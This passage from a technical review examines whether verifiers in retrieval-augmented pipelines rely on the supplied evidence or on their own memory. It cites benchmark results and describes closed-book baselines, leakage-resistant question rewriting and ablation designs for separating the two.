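Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges with and without the source on several benchmarks. On LLM-AggreFact, where the task is to find claims that a source does not support, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Memory was of little use here, so a verifier that does well on such a benchmark must be using the source.

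Other benchmarks are much easier to pass from memory. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to label claims as supported or refuted, first without evidence and then with the correct evidence. The table shows the models' accuracy in both conditions.

| Model | ClimateFEVER | FEVEROUS | HOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
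| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.64 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

Adding the evidence raised scores by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS. On ClimateFEVER, it raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by only 1 point, from 0.83 with the claim alone to 0.84. Reporting 0.84 as the accuracy of evidence-based checking would credit the evidence with results that the model could achieve without it.

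A verifier's score can also rise only slightly with evidence because the verifier can't make much use of it. Qwen3-32B apparently had this problem on HOVER, where it didn't know most of the answers but scored only 0.65 with evidence, compared with 0.64 without it. Interpreting a small gain therefore requires looking at both scores.

A model can also score well without evidence or knowledge if most claims have the same label. The recall figures that Bernardelle and colleagues report imply that this is true of about 70% of the ClimateFEVER claims. A model that always gave that label would score about 0.7. Balanced accuracy would avoid this problem, since the same model would score 0.5.

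The wording of a test answer can also reveal whether the answer is supported. Magata and Shimomura found a case of this in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, an audit presented at ICML 2026. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect answers that the retrieved text does not support. They ran the probes in three conditions: with the question, context and answer; with the question and answer; and with the answer alone.

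On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe given all the inputs scored 0.97 on AUPRC, a measure of detection quality on which 1 is perfect. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the improvement over the baseline. On another test set, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers, a probe given only the answer did nearly as well as one given everything. The signal was much weaker on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers. Tests with shuffled labels, and with answers replaced by hashes (meaningless strings computed from the text), indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a software fault.

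A probe could pick up the model's knowledge of whether an answer is true, but it could also pick up style, since wrong answers that a model wrote to order may read differently from right ones. Results in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) give another reason to suspect this. Its detectors reached F1 scores as high as 0.996 on HaluEval, but all of them stayed below 0.7 on benchmarks whose errors arose naturally in RAG systems. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right. A developer who writes false drafts for a verifier test should therefore include an answer-only condition. This is easy to arrange in the RYR2 test because the same two drafts appear with every passage, so their wording can't reveal the right verdict.

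If a verifier scores high without evidence, the developer cannot tell from the test whether it follows the evidence or its own beliefs when it has both. It may still use evidence when given some. To find out, the developer needs either passages that contradict the verifier's beliefs or questions it cannot answer without the evidence.

Another useful check is to give the verifier the wrong document. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the real source, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so it was clearly reading what it received. Bernardelle and colleagues found that prompt length also matters. They put the correct evidence about four-fifths of the way through a 4,096-token prompt, surrounded by unrelated text about llamas. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ClimateFEVER was 0.33, compared with 0.79 when it saw only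 the claim. Test prompts should therefore be as long and as cluttered as those the verifier will get in the pipeline.

A verifier without evidence can also make answers worse. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a system became less accurate after revising its answers using reports from a judge that saw the question but not the source knowledge. A verifier's memory raises the score only on questions where that memory is more accurate than the draft.

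### Verdicts on questions the verifier cannot answer

If a verifier relies on memory, its verdicts should be worse on questions that it would get wrong itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLM judges in *No Free Labels*. They collected 1,200 answers that six models gave to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and had people label each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw a correct answer and an incorrect one and had to pick the correct one.

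The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the judge always agrees with the human labels and 0 when it agrees only as often as chance would produce. The researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. These are the figures for picking the correct answer:

| Judge and reference | Questions the judge got right | Questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|
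| GPT-4o, no reference | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, human-written reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no reference | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, human-written reference | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Without a reference, both judges judged much more accurately on questions they could answer themselves. A correct human-written reference nearly eliminated that difference. Using the judge's own answer as the reference increased it, because the judge compared the candidates with a correct answer on questions it could answer and with a wrong one on the rest. Something similar may happen when a verifier works out its own answer before reading the draft.

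The same split is useful for a verifier. The developer asks it each question without documents, then compares the accuracy of its verdicts on the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong. If the passages contain the answers and the verifier uses them, its verdicts should be about equally accurate in both groups. A large difference suggests that the verifier still depends on memory, although it could also arise because passages about hard questions are harder to read. The overall score can't reveal this difference, because a verifier that answers 90% of the questions correctly without documents will look reliable even if its verdicts on the other 10% are worthless.

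Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges wrong references. The judges then rejected many more correct answers, so the references did affect their verdicts. In some cases, though, a judge identified the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly. Lee and colleagues would count this as a failure, but it can help users. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they checked in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent. Still, if a judge corrects such errors, its verdicts can't be described as comparisons with the reference.

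### Following a document that is wrong

A verifier that always follows the text would pass every test described so far, but it would also repeat every error in the documents. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models repeat such errors. They asked six models of the time 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses from a medical reference site. Each question came with a relevant document in which the researchers had changed the answer by a small or large amount. They call it *context bias* when a model gives up a correct belief for a wrong document, and *prior bias* when it keeps a wrong belief despite a correct document.

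Context bias was much more common. When only the model's belief was correct, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time, GPT-3.5 63%, and Claude Opus 31%. The paper's summary says models did this "over 60% of the time", but that applies only to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When only the document was correct, all six models kept their wrong belief in 4 to 7% of cases.

Whether a model followed an altered document depended partly on the size of the error. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. It gave the correct dose, 30 mg, when the document listed it, and it also accepted 45 mg from an altered document. But when the document listed 3 mg or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in the answer they had given without it. In the subject where this effect was strongest,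 a 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of that first answer was associated with a 4.5-point decrease in the rate of following the document.

GPT-4o followed most of the false documents in *ClashEval*, yet it rejected most answers that matched a randomly swapped reference in the study by Lee and colleagues. It accepted 60 to 80% of the matching answers when the swaps were plausible, so the believability of the false answers probably explains part of the difference. The tasks also differed, since GPT-4o answered a question after reading a document about it in *ClashEval*, but as a judge it had to call an answer correct when the only support was a bare reference. A verifier's task is somewhere in between, which is a good reason to test it with its own prompt and realistic passages. The number of passages can also change the result. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents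 to the altered one, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38% of the time, compared with 58% in the corresponding run with one document.

### When memory wins and when the text wins

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They identified each model's beliefs by asking about the same fact in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then took passages from existing datasets that either agreed with the belief or plausibly contradicted it, and had a language model rewrite the agreeing passages to contradict the belief absurdly. For example, one model believed that a boulder thrown up by an impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction was that the pull of Mars's gravity had made the grooves, and an absurd one was that a dance party had.

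The same passages then appeared in tasks that called for different kinds of knowledge. When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2, the newest, was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with passages it agreed with. GPT-5 had barely shown this problem as a judge. The tests were different enough that GPT-5.2 isn't necessarily worse, but a model that does well on one test may still do badly on another.

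When the model instead had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, the passage interfered with its answers. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Models thus tended to use whichever source, memory or passage, they were supposed to ignore. Checking a draft against a passage is closest to answering from the passage alone, so the main risk for a verifier is that its memory interferes.

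Sun and colleagues found an example in grading. A passage recommended treating toothache at home with methods such as sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer under test repeated the passage. GPT-4o, the judge, marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the answer with the reference. On a sample of 50 answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human graders, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

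Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the balance between memory and evidence with a formula. Let q be the probability a model gives to an answer before it sees any evidence, and p the probability afterwards. If the evidence proposes the answer v, and y is some other answer, then

log [p(v)/p(y)] = w · log [q(v)/q(y)] + φ

Here w is the weight of the model's earlier belief and φ is the effect of the evidence. A perfectly rational reasoner would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems with answers supplied from outside, the nine models measured had w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their earlier beliefs too little weight.

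Suppose a verifier treats its remembered answer as 100 times as likely as the one in the passage. With w = 1, the passage has to multiply the odds in favor of its answer by more than 100 for the verifier to switch answers. With w = 0.4, a factor of about 6.3 is enough, since 100^0.4 ≈ 6.3. The arithmetic problems don't establish that the formula also holds for retrieved passages. If it does, it would explain how the same model can follow a detailed document, which has a larger φ, and reject a bare reference.

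Kawada and Kellis also asked models whether proposed solutions to logic problems were valid, then gave them the same solutions as outside suggestions while they solved the problems. The models adopted 93 to 100% of the invalid solutions they had correctly rejected. A verifier that rewrites answers might likewise judge a passage correctly and still write an answer that doesn't match its verdict. A test of verdicts alone would miss this, so the developer should also run the RYR2 test on the rewritten answer and count how often "1" appears when the passage gives no location.

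## Measuring what the models already know and choosing test questions

To write passages that contradict what a verifier would answer from memory, a developer first needs to ask it every test question with no passages, draft or search tool. These closed-book answers also give the verifier's own score, the baseline that reports on verification most often omit. Papers commonly give the generator's scores with and without retrieval and the full pipeline's score. Without the verifier's own score, a reader can't tell how much of any gain from adding the verifier could have come from its memory.

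### Running each model on its own

The developer runs the generator and the verifier separately on the whole test set without the documents (closed-book), keeping everything else the same. The answer format has to match the pipeline's, because exact-match scoring may reject a correct answer that is too long. If the pipeline shows the answer options, the closed-book prompt should show them too. A verifier that reads up to three drafts per question has up to three chances to recall the answer, so it should get three closed-book attempts. Benchmark organisers sometimes publish a closed-book score, as with the GPT-4o baseline for MedHopQA, but only for the model they chose.

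Suppose a generator with retrieval scores 60% and adding a verifier raises the score to 66%. If the verifier scores 80% when it answers the questions alone, the developer would do better on this benchmark by using only the verifier. Even a verifier that scores 30% alone could have supplied the whole gain from its own knowledge, because it answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and a 6-point gain requires only 60 more correct answers.

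Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference do worse on questions they can't answer themselves, so closed-book answers also help predict how good a verifier's verdicts will be when the passages don't help. The pattern also held for most judges marking single answers, which is close to what an accept-or-reject verifier does. On that task, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 for questions it could answer and 0.21 for the others.

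### Four groups of questions

The two closed-book runs sort the questions into four groups by which models answered correctly. The table shows these groups for an invented test of 1,000 questions. As in the example at the start, the verifier corrects 80 wrong drafts and makes 20 right ones wrong.

| Who knows the answer | Questions | Wrong drafts | Corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
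| Both models | 400 | 20 | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| Only the verifier | 250 | 120 | 60 | 3 | +57 |
| Only the generator | 50 | 10 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Neither | 300 | 140 | 7 | 6 | +1 |

Verification raises the pipeline's accuracy from 71% to 77%, compared with 45% for the generator alone and 65% for the verifier alone. Retrieval clearly works, since the generator correctly answered 160 of the 300 questions whose answers neither model knew. But verification produced a net gain of 60 questions, and 57 of those came from the group whose answers only the verifier knew. The verifier corrected half of the wrong drafts in that group, but only 5% where neither model knew the answer. A developer might therefore mistake the overall gain for proof that checking against the documents works.

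This pattern suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. The passages may have contained many of those 60 answers, in which case the evidence supported corrections that the verifier would have made without it. Questions that neither model can answer may also be about obscure facts that the retriever rarely finds. The developer should therefore count how often the passages contained the answer in each group. If they contained it for 70% of the wrong drafts in both groups, poor retrieval can't explain the difference between 50% and 5%.

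The groups also provide an estimate of k for the retry formula. The verifier knows 250 of the 550 questions the generator doesn't know, so k is about 45%, well below the verifier's overall score of 65%.

A verifier's approval may mean little if it lacks the knowledge to check the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) paired models as prover and verifier on 513 hard multiple-choice questions. One pair, Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku, accepted 32.1% of the false initial answers unchanged but only 25.0% of the true ones, though the difference may be due to chance. A GPT and Gemini pair accepted 73.5% of the true answers and 36.9% of the false ones. The paper suggests that the verifier in the first pair may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims, and challenged only those it partly understood.

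### Lucky guesses and multiple-choice questions

Sorting questions this way assumes that a right answer shows knowledge, but a model can guess correctly on multiple-choice questions. If both models guess at random on 400 four-option questions that neither knows, an average of 75 (400 × 1/4 × 3/4) will be sorted into the group that only the verifier knows, 75 into the group that only the generator knows, and 25 into the group that both know. Only the remaining 225 will be correctly sorted into the group that neither knows.

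For a whole test, there is a standard correction. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among m options on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/m, and therefore

k = (ms − 1)/(m − 1)

A score of 70% with four options corresponds to k = 60%.

The correction overstates knowledge when models guess better than chance. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex and had two language models write textbooks about it, then 488 four-option exam questions based on those textbooks. Nobody could know the answers without the textbooks. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, but the language models tested averaged 63.8%. By the formula, that average would mean the models knew 52% of the facts.

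DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on these questions, and 46.5% when it saw only the answer options. In its written reasoning, it favoured the most specific option and applied features of real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones. Such cues may be stronger here than in a human-written exam, because language models wrote the questions. A verifier that sees the options can still use them to correct a draft, which will raise the score without any help from memory or documents.

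A developer can measure this by running each model again with the options but without the question. An open-ended version of the test also helps because it gives the model no options to choose from. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues added open-ended answers and systematically altered options to three standard medical test sets, reasoning that a model is unreliable if it changes its answer after a small change in the input. Prompt wording also matters. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reproduces an earlier prompt that told models to guess the most probable option when unsure. Some of its newer prompts instead ask for every correct statement in a list. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

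### How many attempts to allow

A single attempt can miss knowledge that the model has. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that Llama3-8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, but ranked it in the top five for 57.9%. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a case in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong candidate. That ranking came from the model's internal activations, so an ordinary prompt might not bring it out. Still, a verifier that chooses among drafts should also be tested on making that choice closed-book, because it may pick the right answer even when it would never have written it.

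Allowing more attempts can overstate what the verifier knows, since a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right. The developer can count an answer as known if the verifier is right in most attempts, with the options reshuffled each time, but should count it as unknown only if every attempt fails. The questions in between are best reported separately.

The second rule needs more than three attempts per question. If a verifier recalls an answer 30% of the time, it has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three attempts in a row. The question then goes into the "neither" group, and the verifier may recall the answer during the real run and appear to have found it in the passages. With ten attempts, the chance of failing every one drops to about 3%.

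### Where retrieval had room to help

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows, in a medical setting, how much the closed-book score affects what retrieval can add. In its system, a model answers each question three times, once from memory, once from a local collection of medical texts and once from a web search. A verifier compares the three answers and their evidence. Further checks decide whether web evidence may overrule the other two answers, and the system searches again if a conflict remains. By default, the same model answers and verifies, so the verifier has no knowledge beyond the generator's.

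The table compares OpenAI's o3-mini with Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model. MedQA and NEJM-QA are multiple-choice exams, and MedRBench contains patient cases with free-text answers. The local-documents column is for ordinary RAG with keyword search.

| Benchmark and model | Closed-book | Local documents | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, o3-mini | 92.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| MedQA, Qwen | 72.2 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
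| NEJM-QA, o3-mini | 84.1 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| NEJM-QA, Qwen | 66.6 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| MedRBench, o3-mini | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| MedRBench, Qwen | 61.1 | 58.2 | 74.7 |

On the two exams, the system raised o3-mini's scores by less than 1 point and Qwen's by more than 7. A model at 92% has little room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because on MedQA the system removed 28% of Qwen's errors and only 4% of o3-mini's. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, the default system lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242 and raised Qwen's from 0.318 to 0.344. Wang and colleagues conclude that external evidence helps more when the model's own knowledge gives weaker support.

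That is probably right, but these results can't establish it, because a second model was involved. Ordinary retrieval barely changed Qwen's exam scores, so most of its gain came from the web search or the adjudication. The web search ran through GPT-4o. If GPT-4o summarised or selected the results, its own knowledge may have influenced the answers, and this too would help a weak model more than a strong one. Another version of the system used an additional model to assess the web evidence. On MedQA, it scored 83.6 with Qwen, compared with 80.0 for the default version, and 92.1 with o3-mini, slightly below the default. Per-question closed-book scores for GPT-4o and the additional model would show how much of Qwen's gain came from questions those models could already answer.

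Wang and colleagues audited the searches and found that those for MedRBench had retrieved the published case report behind the question in 60 to 78% of cases. The answers may well rest on real evidence, but doctors won't have a published case report for a new patient. The audit found no such matches for MedQA or NEJM-QA.

### Replacing the names in a benchmark

If a verifier already knows most of a benchmark, the "neither" group may be too small to say anything. One remedy is to rewrite the questions so that nobody can know the answers. Liu and colleagues, who found that models could answer more than half of some RAG benchmarks without retrieval, built a procedure for this called SeedRG. They judge a benchmark by two numbers:

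leakage error = Acc(no context)

answerability = Acc(gold) − Acc(no context)

Acc(no context) is closed-book accuracy, and Acc(gold) is accuracy when the model receives exactly the documents that contain the answer. A good benchmark has low leakage error and high answerability. Answerability is the most that perfect retrieval could add to accuracy.

SeedRG starts from an existing question with its documents and works as follows:

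1. A language model extracts a reasoning graph, a network of the entities in the question and documents and the relations that lead to the answer.
2. It proposes a replacement for each entity. The replacement must have the same type, such as a composer for a composer, and the model is unlikely to know it. The program makes the same substitutions in the question, the answer and the documents.
3. The program extracts the graphs again and discards the question if their structure has changed.
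4. A model gets the new question three times without documents. If any reply contains the right answer, the program rejects the question and tries other entities.

One seed question was about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, who is Italian-Scottish. In the new version, the band is "Mellow Vibes Harmony" and the singer is Galician-Welsh. When given no documents, the model replied that it didn't know.

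The graph check is meant to keep difficulty constant. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues rewired the relations but kept the entities, so structure affects difficulty. The table gives the leakage error before and after replacement.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% → 1.4% | 45.9% → 13.5% | 31.1% → 4.1% |
| WikiHop | 62.9% → 11.4% | 38.6% → 12.9% | 40.0% → 5.7% |
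| QASC | 75.0% → 14.0% | 82.0% → 17.0% | 77.0% → 16.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction as at least 78%, but for Claude it was 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on WikiHop. The QASC figures are better than they look because each question has eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

Simply asking a model to write new questions worked less well. Liu and colleagues told it to use entirely different entities and to write questions that required the documents, but the leakage error was still 18 to 53%. One new question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

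Given the gold documents, GPT-5 correctly answered 83.8% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43.2% of the rewritten ones. Claude's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 73.0%. The models may have been relying on memory even when they had the documents, or some rewritten questions may have been faulty. In either case, a verifier may fail to correct a draft answer to a rewritten question for reasons unrelated to leakage, so a developer should separately analyse the questions that the verifier can answer from the gold documents.

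The rewritten questions revealed differences between retrieval systems that the model's memory had hidden. With GPT-5 writing the answers, four systems scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original HotpotQA questions, and between 29.7% and 47.3% on the rewritten ones. Verifiers might also look equally good on a familiar benchmark because they already know the answers.

### Filtering with the verifier in use

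Without documents, GPT-5 answered 1 of the 74 rewritten HotpotQA questions and Claude answered 10. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If a developer had filtered the questions with GPT-5 and then used Claude as the verifier, about one question in eight would still have been open to leakage.

Liu and colleagues generated all the new questions with GPT-4o-mini. If that model also ran the three-query filter, the questions that passed were ones GPT-4o-mini couldn't answer, and stronger models could still be able to answer some of them. The developer should therefore run the filter on the pipeline's own verifier, with the same version and reasoning settings, and repeat it after every model upgrade. Three attempts will miss some answers that the model gives only some of the time, so the developer should also run the surviving questions closed-book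 again and report the score.

Filtering out questions that the generator can already answer is optional. Questions that only the generator can answer are still useful for testing the verifier, because they show how often the verifier overrules a correct draft.

### Finding unfamiliar questions in medicine

Replacing entities lets a developer create as many questions as needed with known answers. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also tests each question several times with different values in the documents, so that a remembered answer or a lucky guess can be right at most once. But several models failed about 30% of the samples even under the easiest conditions, and people had to check and correct those samples by hand.

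Checking is harder in medicine because facts depend on one another. Moving RYR2 to chromosome 19 contradicts little besides a database entry, but changing a treatment can make a passage dangerous. Doctors give beta blockers for the disorder in the RYR2 example because adrenaline can trigger the dangerous rhythms. If a replacement turned the beta blocker into a stimulant, the passage would recommend something that could kill the patient, and rejecting it would be medically correct. An invented drug name avoids this conflict but may give the answer away, since a name ending in "-olol" suggests a beta blocker. SeedRG's type check would catch neither problem, so a clinician has to review the questions.

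Inventing a whole organ removes most of the contradictions with real medicine, but general medical knowledge still helps models guess, as the Glianorex scores showed. Keeping the invention consistent also takes work. Reviewers found internal contradictions in Griot and colleagues' textbooks, including about the organ's exact location.

Test questions can use facts newer than the verifier's training, which have the advantage of being true. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) took 300 news articles published after their models' training ended and had a language model write 600 questions about them. Three small models scored 7 to 16% closed-book and 64 to 70% with the right passages, so some answers could be guessed even though the facts were new. LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark in the next section, also relies on recent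 facts.

Medicine produces plenty of new material. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gains more than a million records a year, according to Wang and colleagues. But a new paper often confirms what earlier ones suggested, so a verifier can predict the result of a trial it has never read about. Exact figures, such as the number of patients who dropped out, are harder to predict, but questions about them may be of little clinical interest. Questions also become less useful once models have trained on the source material. Tang and colleagues drew theirs from 2025 news, and models released in late 2026 may well have trained on those articles. A developer who wants to compare verifiers over several years would have to keep writing new questions, and could not directly compare scores from different sets of questions.

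Private documents, such as a hospital's own protocols, are the best match for a system that will work with them. They are also the most expensive source, because clinicians have to write the questions and answers and someone has to remove patient details first. The hospital may also forbid sending the text to a commercial model, and other researchers can't check the results if the documents stay private. The answers may still be familiar to the verifier, because hospitals base many protocols on published guidelines. A verifier might correctly recall the standard dose of a drug without having seen the local protocol, so the developer still needs the closed-book run. The most informative questions are those on which the hospital departs from the guideline, because an answer remembered from the guideline will then differ from the correct one in the document.

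## Running comparisons that separate retrieval from verifier knowledge

Closed-book scores show how much a verifier could contribute from memory. To measure its actual contribution, a developer has to rerun the pipeline on the same questions, changing only the verifier's input or the model used as the verifier. The difference in scores is the effect of that change.

Kotte (2026), in *PromptPort*, gives a simple example of the method. The task was to read a short text about a photograph and extract six facts, such as the camera, the lens and the aperture. Six language models each produced an answer, and a small verifier with 66 million parameters estimated whether each extracted value was right. The system then kept the best model's value, took another model's value or left the field blank. Kotte removed the verifier's inputs one at a time and measured F1 on the extracted values:

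| What the verifier saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Source text and extracted values | 0.890 |
| Extracted values only | 0.695 |
| Source text only | 0.685 |
| No verifier, strict format rules | 0.685 |
| No verifier, after automatic clean-up of the format | 0.745 |

The evidence in this task is the source text, which contains the answers. Without the text, the verifier could use only what it had learned in training about which values look plausible, and it barely changed the score. Nearly all of the verifier's benefit therefore came from comparing the values with the text.

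The choice of baseline also matters, because 6 of the 20.5 points the full system gained over strict scoring came from repairing badly formatted output, which needs no verifier. If the runs with reduced inputs included that clean-up, as the full system does, they did worse than the clean-up alone. A question-answering pipeline is harder to analyse because a large verifier may do well without the source.

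### Six test conditions

A full comparison needs six conditions. In all of them, the generator works from the passages that the retriever found.

| Condition | What checks the draft | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | Nothing, so the first draft stands | The baseline |
| Real evidence | The verifier, with the retrieved passages | Against no verifier: the whole gain from verification |
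| No evidence | The verifier, with only the question and the draft | Against no verifier: what the verifier can do from memory |
| Another question's documents | The verifier, with passages retrieved for a different question | Against no evidence: the effect of having documents in the prompt, whatever they say |
| Supporting passages removed | The verifier, with the other passages on the subject | Against real evidence: the effect of the text that supports the answer |
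| Generator's own model | The generator's model, with the retrieved passages | Against real evidence: what the stronger model adds |

**The no-evidence run** needs a prompt that makes sense without passages. A verifier told to accept only what the passages support would have to reject every draft, and the score would reflect that instruction rather than the verifier's memory. A neutral instruction, such as to decide whether the draft is correct, works with or without passages. If the deployed prompt is stricter, the developer should run the real-evidence condition with both prompts to see how much the wording alone changes the score.

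The verifier should also receive the draft as a bare answer, without an explanation that could reveal part of the passage, such as "19, because the passage links the disorder to a ryanodine receptor gene". When a verifier without passages rejects a draft, the generator rereads its own passages for the retry and may find the right answer there, so this run can still include some benefit from the documents.

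**Another question's documents.** Extra text can change a model's score even when it contains nothing useful. *RAVENEA* (2025), a benchmark for questions about culture in images, controls for this by comparing retrieved documents with unrelated ones and with strings of random letters. Models scored higher with the retrieved documents than with either control, which suggests that the documents' content mattered and not just the longer prompt. When swapping documents between questions, a developer should check that the new ones don't contain the answer by accident, since passages about another gene, for example, could easily mention chromosome 1.

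**Supporting passages removed.** This is the evidence-blocked condition, and it works only if every supporting passage is removed. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested a small model on 51 questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one passage lowered the answers' F1 by about 0.2, and removing two lowered it by 0.49. For 7 of the 51 questions, the model could still answer when either passage was removed alone, but failed when both were removed. A developer who removed only one would wrongly conclude that the model had answered those questions from memory.

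Finding all the support is difficult because benchmark annotations usually list only enough evidence to settle a question. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had three language models look for further supporting sentences and kept those that at least two of the models found. Lower-ranked passages can replace the removed ones to keep the prompt the same length, but they also need to be checked for support.

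Deng and colleagues also ran a removal test on models that label claims as supported or refuted. Each model cited the sentences behind its verdict, the researchers deleted those sentences, and the model judged the claim again. They repeated this four times. A model that used only the text should have switched to "not enough information". On FEVER claims, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and 2%.

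The paper's abstract concludes that current models depend more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. These figures support a weaker claim, because most of the models lost more than half of their accuracy at the first deletion, and some of the verdicts that survived may have relied on supporting sentences still in the document.

A verdict can also survive because the verifier has learned never to answer "not enough information". After ordinary fine-tuning on claims with their evidence, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96% on FEVER and kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. It may have learned this habit because all of its training claims were either supported or refuted. When the researchers added training examples without the evidence, it kept less than 1%. A developer should check whether the verifier ever reports missing evidence before attributing surviving verdicts to memory.

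**Generator's own model.** If the generator's model achieves most of the gain when it checks its own drafts against the passages, the larger verifier's extra knowledge can't be the main explanation. A small gain is harder to interpret. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right and solver accuracy is the share of all drafts that are right. This is the improvement to expect if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier of a different family.

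Part of the reason is knowledge, since checking an answer to a factual recall question took essentially the same knowledge as producing it. But models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so a verifier from another family might catch more errors without knowing more. To separate these effects, the developer can add a run with a verifier from another family whose closed-book score is close to the generator's.

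In *VeriCite* (2025), changing the verifier made little difference to answer correctness. The system checks whether sources support each statement that the generator, Llama-3-8B, writes. Correctness was 35.8 with Llama-3-8B as the verifier, 37.0 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 36.9 with a specialised model that judges only whether one text follows from another. DeepSeek-R1's wider knowledge seems to have added almost nothing, perhaps because the verifier's task gave it little opportunity to supply answers.

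### Wrong documents can be worse than none

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows that comparing real evidence only with irrelevant documents can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered questions about well-known subjects with instructions to use only the supplied passages. With the retrieved passages, it was right 77.6% of the time. With irrelevant passages, it was never right, because it always replied that it did not have enough information. By this comparison, the retrieved passages added 77.6 percentage points of accuracy.

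But when the model was given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, it scored 83.7%. For example, it could name a football player's team from memory, but with retrieval it declined to answer when the retriever missed the relevant passage. The test had only 37 distinct questions, and the changed instruction probably caused much of the difference. Even so, retrieval looked indispensable compared with one control and slightly harmful compared with the other.

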